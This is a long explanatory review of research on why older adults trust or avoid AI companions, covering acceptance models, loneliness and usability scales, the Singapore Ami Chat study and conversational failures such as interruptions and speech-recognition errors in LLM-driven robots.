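# Why older adults trust or avoid AI companions: understanding, interruption and social substitution

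## What is an AI companion for older people, and how is trust in one studied?

An AI companion is a conversational computer system that someone uses for company. Some firms build products for this purpose, but people also start with a general assistant that answers questions or plays the radio and end up chatting with it about their day. Older people are an obvious audience because bereavement, poor health and a smaller income can leave them with fewer chances to talk to anyone. It is less clear whether they want an AI companion or would trust it with anything important, and researchers have been asking them for about twenty years.

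AI companions for older people come in roughly three kinds. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a phone or computer, and using it is much like texting someone who always replies at once. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa usually runs on a loudspeaker with no face. The person calls it by name, says something aloud and hears a short answer. A tabletop robot such as ElliQ has a body that moves or lights up as it speaks, which gives the person something to look at, and it may start the conversation itself.

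*Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field in a similar way but adds animated on-screen characters as another category. This systematic review covers 72 papers containing 78 user studies. Only 17 of the papers deal with companions in the strict sense. The others deal with exercise coaches, therapists, sources of health information and similar agents, so the review's findings about acceptance apply only partly to companions.

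Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce replies on almost any subject, changed the kind of conversation people can have with these devices. Most earlier companions followed scripts, and in some experiments a hidden person supplied the replies, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". Studies that An and colleagues cite found that older users struggled to remember the right voice commands, and that Alexa was useful for daily tasks over a year but could not keep a conversation going. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital companionship to capability building*, say current systems can sustain open-ended dialogue and adapt their style, but warn that fluent replies may still be inaccurate or unsuitable.

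Research lags behind the products. Only one of the 17 studies reviewed in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* also reports that the stronger evidence concerns smart speakers and robots. Much of what researchers know about older people's reactions therefore comes from machines that could not hold an open conversation. Complaints about clumsy dialogue may be out of date, but worries about privacy and dependence probably still apply.

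### Trust, acceptance and use

Trust in a companion is the willingness to rely on it or confide in it even though it could fail or do harm. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025), a review of 47 papers, separates trust in a robot's performance from relational trust, which means accepting the robot as a social partner. A man who counts on a robot to remind him to take his tablets trusts its performance. If he also tells it that he is frightened of moving into a care home, he needs relational trust, and punctual reminders give him little reason for that.

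Acceptance is a broader and vaguer idea than trust. It means a person's readiness to have an AI companion around, and researchers usually measure it with questions about usefulness, ease of use and enjoyment. Intention to use is whether people say they would use a system after trying or seeing it, and continued use is whether they are still using it weeks or months later.

Older people's trust in a technology does not always match their use of it. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (Risvy, Theodoratos and Pradhan, 2026) describes an older person who went on using a password manager, a program that stores passwords, but kept a spare record in case of errors and saw that precaution as a sign of not trusting the program. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with trust higher than intention to use, among older adults who tried a voice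 companion for talking over their memories. They rated enjoyment at 4.24 out of 5, and understanding and trust at 82.8 out of 100. Intention to use was lowest, at 3.92 out of 5. Seven people gave it the top mark and seven gave the midpoint or less, which suggests that some people can enjoy a companion without wanting one.

Gul and colleagues found no agreed way to measure trust. In 14 of the 47 papers they reviewed, researchers used an acceptance questionnaire as a stand-in. A popular one, the Almere questionnaire, has 39 items under ten headings. One heading is trust, which includes the item "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice". Someone could agree with that because they would take its advice about vitamins, yet still keep every private matter from it. Behaviour can also be misleading, because people may follow a robot for reasons other than trust. In one experiment Gul and colleagues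 describe, participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were keen to take part in science and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers.

Trust also changes over time. Across 59 studies, Risvy and colleagues found that good experiences mostly built trust in the same brand or type of device, whereas bad experiences also reduced trust in other technology. One woman, after someone hacked her Facebook account, would no longer say a password aloud because smartphones might be listening. They also found that some people deliberately used distrust to keep technology at a distance. One older person objected to a mobile phone from the family because a daughter could use it to keep checking up on them. A low trust score can therefore reflect a considered refusal, which better explanations of the device will not necessarily change.

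### Loneliness and social isolation

In *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) describes loneliness as a painful feeling that arises when people's relationships fall short of the ones they want. Social isolation is an objective shortage of social contact, and WHO estimates that it affects up to one in three older adults. A person can be lonely without being isolated, as a man with a busy social life may be after his wife's death, or isolated without being lonely. Zhou and colleagues caution that many older people have strong social networks, and that many who use AI do so to learn or solve problems and don't want artificial company.

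The difference between loneliness and isolation matters because a companion could ease loneliness while the number of human contacts stays the same or falls. A researcher who measures only loneliness would record a success in both cases. Satake and colleagues found that 12 of their 17 studies assessed loneliness and none assessed isolation with a validated scale. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) measured both, using a loneliness scale and the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale. The Lubben scale counts the relatives and friends a person is in contact with, can talk to privately and can call on for help, but not AI systems.

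### What each kind of study can show

In a video-based interview, researchers show people a recording of a companion and ask what they think of it. This is inexpensive and reaches people who would never let a robot into their home, but participants can only imagine living with the device. Of the 47 papers that Gul and colleagues reviewed, thirteen relied on pictures, videos or simulators, and another eleven used no robot.

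In a co-design workshop, older people discuss and change proposed designs. Desai and colleagues, whose study An and colleagues review, combined interviews and co-design with ten older adults on a voice system for learning about health. Participants wanted to know the source of every piece of information. Workshops are good at bringing out reasons like this, but with ten people they cannot show how common a view is, and people do not always use what they asked for.

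In a single-session study, participants talk to a working system, often in a laboratory, and then fill in a questionnaire. Misheard words and awkward pauses show up quickly, but the system is still new to participants and a researcher is usually close by to help. Almost half the studies in Gul and colleagues' review took place in laboratories, compared with 11% in homes.

A home trial leaves the companion with people for days or months, where it has to fit around television, visitors and bad moods. The length of the trial matters because early benefits may not last. An and colleagues found 36 studies that reported effects on older adults' health, and only five followed people for more than two months. In a trial of a computerised walking coach, the gain in steps was no longer significant by twelve months. Many home trials also lack a comparison group. Satake and colleagues had to base all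 their pooled results on before-and-after scores, and people who join a study at a low point may well feel better some weeks later even without a companion.

A cross-sectional survey questions many people once. Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China, and found that those who used AI for company were less lonely. The AI may have eased their loneliness, but less lonely people may also be more willing to try it, or something the researchers did not measure may explain both. Researchers cannot tell which from a single round of questions. The participants were also not chosen at random, so the share of users in the sample, 39%, does not give a rate for the city.

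In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to get the companion, get something else or wait. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* is one such trial, with older adults living at home in Japan. Because the groups should start out alike, a later difference between them is good evidence that the companion caused it. Satake and colleagues found only three randomised trials among their 17 studies. Participants still know whether they have a robot, which can affect how lonely they say they feel.

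The findings depend on who takes part, and studies define "older" differently. Across the studies An and colleagues reviewed, the youngest participant's age ranged from 50 to 77. Only 25 of the 47 papers in Gul and colleagues' review included people aged 60 or over, and in one robot study the average age was 24. Most samples are small (65 of An and colleagues' 78 studies had fewer than 50 older participants), and about two-thirds of participants were women. Where researchers reported education, better-educated people were usually the majority. People who dislike the idea of a talking machine seldom volunteer for a study of one, so many samples lean towards people already open to technology. The results are therefore probably more favourable to companions than they would be in a more typical group.

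### Reading the two common scales

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale has 20 items, which people rate from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scoring on nine items and add up the scores. Totals range from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean greater loneliness. *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults* classifies totals below 28 as little or no loneliness, 28 to 43 as moderate and above 43 as high.

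Large surveys often measure loneliness with three questions that avoid the word "lonely". They ask how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 (hardly ever), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), so totals run from 3 to 9, and one changed answer can move the total by a sixth of that range. *Single-item versus scale* compares this indirect approach with the direct question "How often do you feel lonely?", which some people may be less willing to answer frankly.

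Totals from different versions of the three-question UCLA loneliness scale are not directly comparable. In *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a nationwide Japanese survey, each of the same three questions had four possible answers, so totals could range from 3 to 12. Someone who answers "sometimes" to all three questions scores 9 on this version, while someone who answers "some of the time" to all three scores 6 on the version Chen and colleagues used. The abbreviation "UCLA-3" is also ambiguous, since some researchers use it for the three-question form and others for the third edition of the full 20-item scale.

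The System Usability Scale measures how easy people find a system to use. People rate ten statements, half favourable and half unfavourable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers subtract 1 from each rating of a favourable statement, subtract each rating of an unfavourable one from 5, add the ten results and multiply by 2.5 (Hyzy, 2022). Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Someone who rates every statement 3 gets a score of 50, and the average across hundreds of studies is 68, so a score of 60 is below average. *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* (Hyzy, 2022) found that the average of 68 also applies to health apps when fitness apps, which score much higher, are excluded.

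Anne is an animated talking assistant that people with dementia and their caregivers tried at home. *Usability and Acceptance of the Embodied Conversational Agent Anne* reports mean scores on a usability scale of 67.1 for the older adults and 71.4 for the caregivers, both about average. On individual items, the older adults mostly agreed that Anne was easy to use (4.1 out of 5), but their answers fell near the middle on whether they would need technical help (2.9). *An augmented reality interface to control a collaborative robot in rehab* notes that the scale cannot locate a usability problem. The scale also does not measure trust, and people may find a companion very easy to use but still not confide in it.

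### What older people worry about

Three concerns recur in the user studies. The first to surface is often understanding, meaning whether the companion grasps what a person says and feels and knows what they like. An and colleagues report one study in which conversational breakdowns affected older adults' acceptance more than younger adults', and another in which voice assistants failed to understand the dialects and accents of Black older adults. People also worry about interruption. Participants in one study preferred a system that waits until someone speaks to it, and some in another liked the idea of exercise reminders if they could turn them off completely. The third concern is social substitution, in which the companion replaces human contact. Older adults who tried a digital pet enjoyed its company but feared that it would reduce their contact with real people.

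Other worries have less to do with conversation. An and colleagues found nine studies that identified older adults' concerns. Participants in all nine worried about privacy, mostly that recordings would leak or that companies would pass them on. In five, participants feared becoming dependent and no longer thinking for themselves or getting up to fetch their own slippers. Some also feared that using such a device would mark them as old and unable to cope. They tended to say it would suit people with failing memory or poor health, and avoided it themselves.

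Of the 15 studies in the review that reported a level of acceptance, 11 found it low. Most of the systems studied were built for health purposes and predate LLMs, so this result is a weak guide to how people would receive a current chatbot. Even with those earlier systems, older adults became more accepting when someone explained what a system could do, especially if that matched a need they already had.

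## What makes an older person willing to try one?

In a study published in *Innovation in Aging* in 2026, researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) invited 140 people aged 60 to 89, all living in the community, to one session with Ami Chat, an LLM companion the team had built. They then surveyed the participants' attitudes and their intention to use a social chatbot in daily life. According to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*, Ami Chat listens and speaks, so nobody has to type, and it has large buttons and a cartoon avatar, a warm-hearted Singaporean woman who replies in short, colloquial phrases.

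The sessions took place in a controlled setting, so the study captures first impressions but not whether people keep using a companion after the first weeks. It does allow a comparison between two kinds of reason for being willing to try one: feeling able to use it and liking the conversation.

### The acceptance model

The researchers started from the Senior Technology Acceptance Model. Earlier models explain technology use mainly by whether people find it useful and easy. Chen and Chan added health, abilities and social circumstances in *Gerontechnology acceptance by elderly Hong Kong Chinese* (2014), a survey of 1,012 people aged 55 and over about technology in general. Their model accounted for 68% of the variation in use. Confidence, anxiety, health and the availability of help predicted use better than usefulness and ease did. *The Factors Influencing Older Adults’ Decisions Surrounding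 Adoption of Technology* notes that people in the survey who found technology useful and easy did have a better attitude towards it, but attitude did not significantly predict use. For example, a woman may like the idea of video calls but never make one because nobody has shown her how.

The original questionnaire had 38 items and could take more than half an hour in an interview. Chen and Lou (2020) used the same Hong Kong data to cut it to 14 items in four parts in *Measuring Senior Technology Acceptance*. The last column below gives the direct link between each part and how much technology people said they had used over the past year. A figure of 0.55 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that part reported 0.55 standard deviations more use, with the other parts held equal.

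| Part | What the items ask | Direct link with use |
|---|---|---|
| Control beliefs (4 items) | Could the person be skilful with technology, finish a task after a demonstration, afford it and get hold of it when needed? | 0.55 |
| Health (5 items) | How good are general health and concentration? How satisfied is the person with relationships, support from friends and family, and quality of life? | 0.19 |
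| Attitudinal beliefs (3 items) | Would technology be useful and make the person more effective? Does the person like the idea? | 0.07 |
| Anxiety (2 items) | Does the person feel apprehensive, or hesitate for fear of a mistake they cannot correct? | −0.05 |

Only two of the five "health" items are about health. The other three are about satisfaction with life and with other people. The five items are also only loosely related, as their common factor explains 45.5% of the variation in them, below the usual threshold of 50%. Two people with the same health score may therefore differ widely in their health and satisfaction, which matters for one of the Singapore findings.

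The SUTD team added three measures of how the conversation felt. Human-likeness is how much the chatbot seems like a person. Authenticity is how genuine and responsive it feels. The third, which the researchers call AI social interaction intensity and I'll call closeness, is how much the exchange resembles talking with a friend. Feeling understood by the chatbot is presumably part of closeness.

### From 26% to 53%

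The researchers entered these measures in steps. Without any of them, the best guess at each participant's intention to use the chatbot is the group average, which will be off by a different amount for each person. In the SUTD data, guesses based on the acceptance model answers reduced the total squared error by 26%, which is what "explaining 26% of the variation" means. Adding the three conversational measures removed a further 27% of the original error, bringing the total to 53%.

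Chance alone would not produce a gain of that size, since three meaningless measures would add only a point or two, on average, in a sample of 140. But the split between the two steps depends partly on their order, because anything the two sets of measures share counts towards the set entered first. If the researchers had entered the conversational measures first, the acceptance model would probably have looked even weaker. As in most questionnaires of this kind, each person also rated the closeness of the chat and their own intention on the same occasion. Anybody in a generous mood would have marked both high, which inflates the link between them.

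Even so, 26% is far below the 68% in Hong Kong. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Chen and Chan were predicting reported use of technology in general and the SUTD team was predicting intention to use one kind of chatbot. The gap is still plausible, because confidence with devices is a good predictor of who has a smartphone but a weaker predictor of who wants to chat with a cartoon character.

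Participants in the Singapore study were most inclined to use Ami Chat when they felt able to operate it and had support, when it seemed authentic, and when the exchange felt close and reciprocal. *Factors influencing older adults’ adoption of AI voice assistants*, a study in two retirement communities in Shanxi, China, also found that support, trust and expected usefulness were associated with intention to use, but other people's encouragement was not. If that holds more widely, spending half an hour showing someone how a companion works may do more than repeated urging from family. Yow Wei Quin, who led the Singapore study, recommends introducing companions with hands-on help and clear tutorials.

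A small follow-up raises some doubt about how close a person needs to feel to a companion to want to use it. *An Avatar-Guided Integrated Platform for Social and Cognitive Engagement in Older Adults* (Ouyang and Yow, 2026) reports on twelve nursing home residents in China, aged 74 to 88, who spent 30 minutes with an app that combined a voice chatbot with thinking games. Their intention to use it averaged 4.75 out of 5, and the spread of scores implies ten 5s, one 4 and one 3. The rating of the avatar as a friend averaged 5.6 out of 7, but the standard deviation was 2.46, close to the largest possible for that average, so most of those who answered must have rated it near 7 and a few near 1. Some residents apparently wanted to use the app without regarding the avatar as a friend at all. They may have wanted it for the games, and with twelve people and no comparison group the result is only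 a hint.

### Poorer health, greater willingness

In the Singapore study, people who rated their health less positively were more willing to use the chatbot. In Hong Kong, people in better health used technology more. One possible reason for the difference is that using technology in general takes eyesight, concentration and patience, so good health helps, while a companion offers conversation, which people whose lives have become harder may want most.

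The researchers interpret the pattern in roughly this way. It came mainly from difficulty concentrating and lower satisfaction with life, and Yow suggests that less satisfied people may be more motivated to explore technology that could offer conversation or support. The health scale's loose make-up supports this reading, because an unhappy person in good physical health can score low. For the same reason, it would overstate the finding to say that people in poor health want companions.

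Illness may even make older people expect less of a companion. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an American survey, found that people with three or more chronic conditions were less likely to expect a talking companion to ease their loneliness, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for age and other characteristics. People who reported memory problems were somewhat more likely to expect this, but that difference also faded after adjustment.

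The Singapore result seems at odds with what older people often tell researchers, that such devices would suit someone frailer than themselves. Perhaps people who see themselves as frail agree, and so are more willing to try one. The result is also a reason to take care over consent, because if willingness is greatest among people who find it hard to concentrate, the keenest users may also be the least able to keep track of what the companion is and where their conversations are sent.

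### Why human-likeness counted against Ami Chat

The most widely reported finding is that participants who saw Ami Chat as more human-like were less willing to use it, once the researchers took closeness into account. This result depends heavily on the adjustment for closeness, and a little algebra shows how much.

Suppose that two things predict intention, human-likeness and closeness, and that all three are standardised, meaning that each score is a distance from the average in standard deviations. Let r1 be the correlation between human-likeness and intention, r2 the correlation between closeness and intention, and r12 the correlation between human-likeness and closeness. The coefficient for human-likeness with closeness held constant is then

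b1 = (r1 − r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

The top line is the simple correlation r1 minus r2·r12, the correlation human-likeness would show only because it goes along with closeness. If r1 is smaller than that product, b1 is negative, even when r1 is positive.

This example uses invented numbers, not the Singapore data. If r1 is 0.35, r2 is 0.65 and r12 is 0.75, then r2·r12 is 0.4875 and the numerator is 0.35 − 0.4875 = −0.1375. The denominator is 0.4375, so b1 is about −0.31. The coefficient for closeness is about 0.89.

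Suppose two people in this made-up group feel equally close to the chatbot, but one finds it one standard deviation more human-like. The equation predicts that this person's intention to use it will be 0.31 lower. But people who find the chatbot more human-like usually feel closer to it as well. Someone one standard deviation above average on human-likeness is, on average, 0.75 above average on closeness, which adds about 0.66 to the prediction. The net effect is +0.35, the simple correlation at the start, so overall, people who find the chatbot more human-like are more willing to use it.

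Summaries of this result should therefore include the condition. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) left it out, reporting that participants who perceived Ami Chat as more human-like had a lower intention to use it. That sentence would be false for the invented group. The negative coefficient in Singapore is compatible with a simple correlation that is positive, negative or close to zero.

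In this example, if r1 were 0.50 instead of 0.35 and nothing else changed, b1 would be +0.03. When two predictors overlap heavily, a moderate change in one correlation can remove or reverse the effect.

*Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot from the same laboratory, found the same pattern. In it, 32 people aged 66 to 85 talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. Closeness predicted intention with a coefficient of 1.30, and human-likeness with one of −0.65. Standardised coefficients above 1 can arise only when predictors are correlated. If these two were standardised and were the only ones in the equation, the correlation between human-likeness and closeness must have been at least 0.66, not far from the invented 0.75. Finding the pattern twice makes a chance result less likely, but both studies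 came from the same team and used the same chatbot, and 32 people are very few for separating the effects of measures that overlap this much. Participants also felt closer to the chatbot when they found it more empathetic and sociable.

### Does this mean that chatbots should not pretend to be people?

Yow concludes in Asia Research News that someone may welcome a chatbot that converses well and still dislike one that passes itself off as a person. The data give this some support but don't test it.

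Participants in the study were invited to talk to a chatbot, Ami Chat, which appeared as a cartoon and was not presented as human. They all used the same version, so differences in how human-like they found it could reflect their temperament as much as its design. Someone who finds talking machines unsettling, for example, might rate Ami Chat as uncannily lifelike and also not want to use it again. To learn how making a companion more or less human-like affects people, researchers would have to build several versions and randomly assign people to them.

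Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, came closer to doing this, though their 180 participants were much younger, with an average age of 29. Participants first read a conversation between a person and a social chatbot. How human-like they found the chatbot was almost unrelated to their intention to use it (a correlation of 0.07). They then rated five more chats, each in two versions, one with a schematic picture and a neutral name and the other with a human-looking cartoon and a popular human name. Intention was slightly higher for the human versions, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for age and gender. The names and pictures also hardly changed how human the chatbots seemed, with averages of 3.62 and 3.56 out of 7. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that a human name and face put people off. Little can be concluded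 from it about older people, or about speaking to a chatbot aloud.

Part of the trouble is that "human-like" covers several things. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Smit, 2026) uses answers from 373 people to separate human-likeness in a chatbot's appearance, its capacities (feeling, communicating, choosing, thinking) and its personality (competence, warmth, morality). An older person might welcome warmth and good conversation but be disturbed by the suggestion that the machine has wishes. The four-item scale that Rüth and colleagues used combines these, with one item on whether the chatbot communicates naturally and another on whether it has a will of its own.

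This suggests a reason for the Singapore reversal. Warmth and natural conversation probably contribute to both closeness and human-likeness. Holding closeness constant removes their contribution, and the human-likeness that remains may be mostly the odd part, where a machine seems alive but the person feels no closer to it. This is a guess, but it would explain why Ami Chat could do well with a persona that is already quite human. Its avatar is a woman with a nationality, a temperament and a local way of speaking, and participants who found it authentic were still among the most willing.

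A companion can seem human without pretending to be human. One with a warm voice can remind its user every day that it is a machine, while a stiff, formal text service can hide the fact. *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Dubé, 2026) examined the two separately in a mock matchmaking exercise. Its 307 participants rated written answers from a possible partner, labelled as either a human or an AI, without knowing that an LLM had written all of them. The label made no significant difference to how close or how romantically interested people felt, but how good and how human-like the answers seemed did matter. Rating a possible partner's answers is very different from spending an afternoon with Ami Chat, but the result suggests that a developer might be honest about what a companion is, without making it less human-like, and lose little of its appeal.

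### Imagining a companion and meeting one

Older people had strong views on deception before LLM companions reached them. In June 2020, Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 members of an online research panel in Oregon, publishing the results in 2023. Respondents were aged 25 to 88, and 60% were over 64. The survey explained that some robots could hold conversations, showed pictures of two, ElliQ and GenieConnect, and asked respondents whether such a companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely.

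Most respondents (68.7%) answered "probably no" or "definitely no", including 76% of those aged 65 and over and 58% of younger respondents. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of a more hopeful answer fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, or roughly a third over twenty years. A further analysis found this link only among people with a master's degree, who made up 42% of the sample, so the age difference may not hold in a less educated population.

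About 84% of respondents were highly confident with computers. One, a self-described retired "techie", was happy to give orders to a Google Home speaker but thought social interaction was different. Another 22 people wrote that they would rather have a human or a pet.

Survey respondents rated how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main support person let them believe that the companion was a real human. Overall, 69.3% were somewhat or very uncomfortable with this, as were 73% of those aged 65 and over. Women were less comfortable than men, and people confident with computers had about twice the odds of being more comfortable. Several respondents said that their answer would depend on how far the dementia had progressed, and sixteen thought that by then they would have no opinion or would not care.

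That objection is as much to a carer's conduct as to a machine. A person could hold it firmly and still enjoy talking to Ami Chat, knowing what it is. The Singapore study doesn't weaken the objection, because its participants were never misled.

In 2020, the Oregon respondents were judging still pictures, and most companions followed scripts. Older people can now talk to a companion in their own words about any subject, and some do so regularly. For *Can an AI chatbot help older adults feel less lonely?*, Mikhail (2025) interviewed Brenda Lam, a 69-year-old retired banker in Singapore who uses Ami-Go, the chatbot that grew out of Ami Chat, at least once a week. She usually asks it for ideas about how to enjoy life and says that it motivates her. Journalists can usually find a satisfied user, so Lam's example shows only that such people exist, but the Oregon respondents had little chance of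 knowing anyone like her in 2020.

The difference between the Oregon and Singapore findings can't show how far attitudes have moved, because the countries, devices and questions all differ. Someone who doubts that a machine would cure loneliness may still be willing to use one, for instance to settle an argument about an old film or to have something to talk to while the kettle boils.

The same person might also answer differently before and after a session. Someone asked about a picture has to imagine the rest from films, news stories and bad experiences with telephone menus, and must also predict how they would feel. The retired techie said, "I'm not sure how I would feel if I actually interacted with one." In a session, they meet a particular robot, which may be friendlier or duller than the one they imagined. Experience was also the strongest correlate of intention in the study by Rüth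 and colleagues, at 0.84, although people who like the idea of social chatbots are more likely to have used them already.

Sessions also bias opinions, mostly in the companion's favour. Novelty and willing volunteers are the usual causes, but in Singapore the researchers asking for opinions were also from the team that had built the chatbot, which makes it harder for participants to be blunt. Pictures probably make older people look more reluctant than they would be in practice, and sessions make them look keener. Asking the same people before and after a session would narrow the gap, provided that the researchers also counted everyone who declined the invitation.

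## When does a companion seem to understand what someone says and feels?

Once a session begins, an older person soon forms a view of whether the companion understands them. Understanding can mean three things. Suppose a widow says, "I didn't go to the club on Thursday. It's not the same without Ken." The companion has to get the words right, including "didn't". It has to follow the conversation, so that it replies about the club and treats Ken as someone she misses. It also has to respond appropriately to her feelings, so it probably shouldn't reply with a cheerful list of other nearby clubs.

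If a companion misses the word "didn't", it will ask whether she enjoyed herself, and nothing it then says about Ken will sound right. Even if it hears every word correctly, she can feel that it hasn't understood her.

### From a spoken sentence to a spoken reply

A typical LLM companion robot passes speech through a chain of separate programs. Researchers at Ghent University built one from Pepper, a humanoid robot, and ChatGPT 3.5, and tried it with seven older adults at home. In *Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction* (2025) they set out how one exchange works:

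1. A speech recognition service turns the person's voice into text while they are still talking.
2. Another program monitors the sound for silence. After about 0.8 seconds of it, the software treats the person's turn as over. If the person resumes within that time, the software discards any reply it has started.
3. The LLM writes a reply, working from the new text, the conversation so far, notes on the person and instructions about the character it should play.
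4. A speech program reads the reply aloud sentence by sentence, without waiting for the LLM to finish. Lights in the robot's eyes show whether it is listening, processing or speaking.

Speech recognisers make more errors with some older voices than with others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review, cites a test in which 83 older adults spoke the kind of commands people give to Alexa. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) of 0.21 for speakers with dementia and about 0.08 for those with normal cognition. Mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, made no significant difference. These rates may not hold for conversation, such as reminiscing about a first job. The same review cites a 2020 study in which commercial recognisers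 had nearly twice the error rate with Black speakers as with White speakers. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, a 2026 review of 40 studies, concludes that speech recognition limits such systems more than the sophistication of their algorithms does.

The 0.8-second limit comes from research on human conversation, where a pause of 0.6 to 0.8 seconds typically means that someone has finished. An older person trying to remember the name of a street may need longer, so the Ghent team adjusted the limit to each person's rhythm before every session. However, a longer limit delays every reply, including those to people who have finished.

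Hearing loss makes a companion's speech harder to understand. In tests of Lola, a tool for people who care for someone with dementia, audio-only output frustrated users with impaired hearing, although carers with poor sight preferred voice to text. Pepper has a tablet screen, but the Ghent team left it blank during conversations, so anyone who missed a word had nothing to read.

In a chain like this, the LLM receives only text. If the widow's voice shakes when she mentions Ken, the transcript doesn't show it. The transcript also doesn't usually show which words the recogniser got wrong, so the LLM may reply sensibly to something she never said.

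### Cutting in and long silences

*Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025) is a Swedish study of an early LLM companion that connected GPT-3.5 to Furhat, a robot with a face projected from inside its head. In autumn 2022, six people aged 66 to 86 talked to the robot in English for about nine minutes on average. It interrupted each of them an average of 14 times.

The robot Furhat stopped listening after 1.2 seconds of silence without signalling it, and GPT-3.5 then took two or three seconds to reply. Some people paused to find an English word, and the robot started talking just as they found it. Others had finished, heard nothing and carried on to keep the conversation going. One man, describing his work with sign language, waited 3.5 seconds and then added to his sentence, and the robot talked over him. Making the robot wait longer prevents some of these interruptions,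 but it also lengthens the silence that leads to others.

Recognition errors were less common, at between three and four per conversation, but could be very hard to recover from. One woman said that she read a lot and liked picking berries. The recogniser put "locks" into the transcript, and the robot asked her to explain what locks were. She brought up berries again, but it returned to locks, and she finally asked whether it wanted to know how to pick berries. GPT-3.5's replies fit the transcript quite well, but she could not see the transcript, so the robot made no sense to her.

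Irfan and colleagues changed the robot and tried it with 28 other people, also aged 66 to 86, in March 2023. It now spoke Swedish, used a newer version of GPT-3.5, talked at 80% of its usual speed and waited 1.8 seconds before treating the person's turn as over. A red light came on when it stopped listening, and it looked away while preparing a reply, as a person might while thinking. Interruptions fell to 3.18 per conversation. These conversations were a little shorter, but interruptions per minute still fell from about 1.5 to 0.4.

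The researchers credit the light and the averted gaze. They may be right, but they also changed the language, lengthened the pause and told people not to speak while the light was red, so the study cannot show how much each change contributed. After someone finished speaking, the silence lasted about 4.2 seconds (1.8 seconds of waiting plus an average of 2.4 for GPT-3.5), which was probably no shorter than before. People may tolerate a long silence better when they can see the reason for it. They also seem to forgive occasional interruptions, since the robot interrupted 24 of the 28 people at least once, yet 71% agreed that it had not interrupted them.

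In the second round, the speech recogniser transcribed 81% of the words people spoke. Long answers sometimes reached GPT-3.5 incomplete, but its replies were general enough to keep the conversation going. Such replies spare people the annoyance of repeating themselves, but they also hide the failure. Someone who has just described a row with their daughter can't tell from "That sounds difficult" how much of the story GPT-3.5 received.

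### Easier conversation, little more companionship

People may feel little connection with a companion mainly because talking to it is irritating. If so, fixing the conversation should help them feel connected. Researchers came close to testing this in *Focus group-led refinement of an LLM-enabled companion robot for older people*. In the first round, 18 older people living in the community used Sota, a tabletop robot made by Vstone, with GPT-4o as its language model. The researchers then changed the speech output, simplified the cues that show whose turn it is, and introduced streaming speech recognition, which transcribes a sentence as the person speaks it. They compared the two rounds for the 17 eligible people who remained.

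The median delay before a reply fell from 9.8 seconds in the first round to 4.7 in the second, and the share of spoken words missing from the recogniser's transcript fell from 37% to 7%. If someone said "My sister isn't coming on Sunday because her hip is bad," the LLM would have received about seven of the eleven words in the first round, and might well have missed "isn't". In the second, it would usually have received all of them or all but one. This measure counts only missing words, so it would not include errors such as "hip" transcribed as "ship". The average score on the System Usability Scale rose from 56.2 to 66.9, just below the usual average of 68.

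Participants found the conversations smoother and the replies better suited to what they had said. But scores hardly changed on the Godspeed questionnaire, which measures how human-like, likeable and intelligent a robot seems, among other things. Participants still reported interruptions and superficial talk, and felt only modest companionship.

Halving Sota's delay and recovering most of the missing words made conversation a good deal easier but did very little for closeness. The researchers conclude that companionship needs something more, such as shared memories, a character suited to the person's age and some give and take, but they did not test those additions. Another possible explanation is that closeness develops only when conversation runs at something like a human pace. Even the shorter delay, 4.7 seconds, was about six times as long as the pause that normally ends a turn between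 people.

The study also had no comparison group. People who come back to a robot already know how to use it, which could account for some of the rise in usability. Its novelty has also worn off, which could have cancelled out a small gain in companionship. With 17 people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest change.

A hospital study in Paris found a similar split with a different robot. Blavette (2025), in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, studied 28 people aged 60 and over who talked to ARI, a wheeled robot 1.65 metres tall, while attending a geriatric day hospital. The first group used a version that relied mostly on rules and stored answers, and the second used one with Vicuna-13B, an LLM that the researchers ran on their own servers to keep control of the data. Comprehension failures, in which the robot was silent or gave a stock reply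 such as "I don't understand", fell from 47.2% of exchanges to 17%. Relevant answers rose from 25% of exchanges to 74.5%, and usability scores rose from 40.0 to 60.4.

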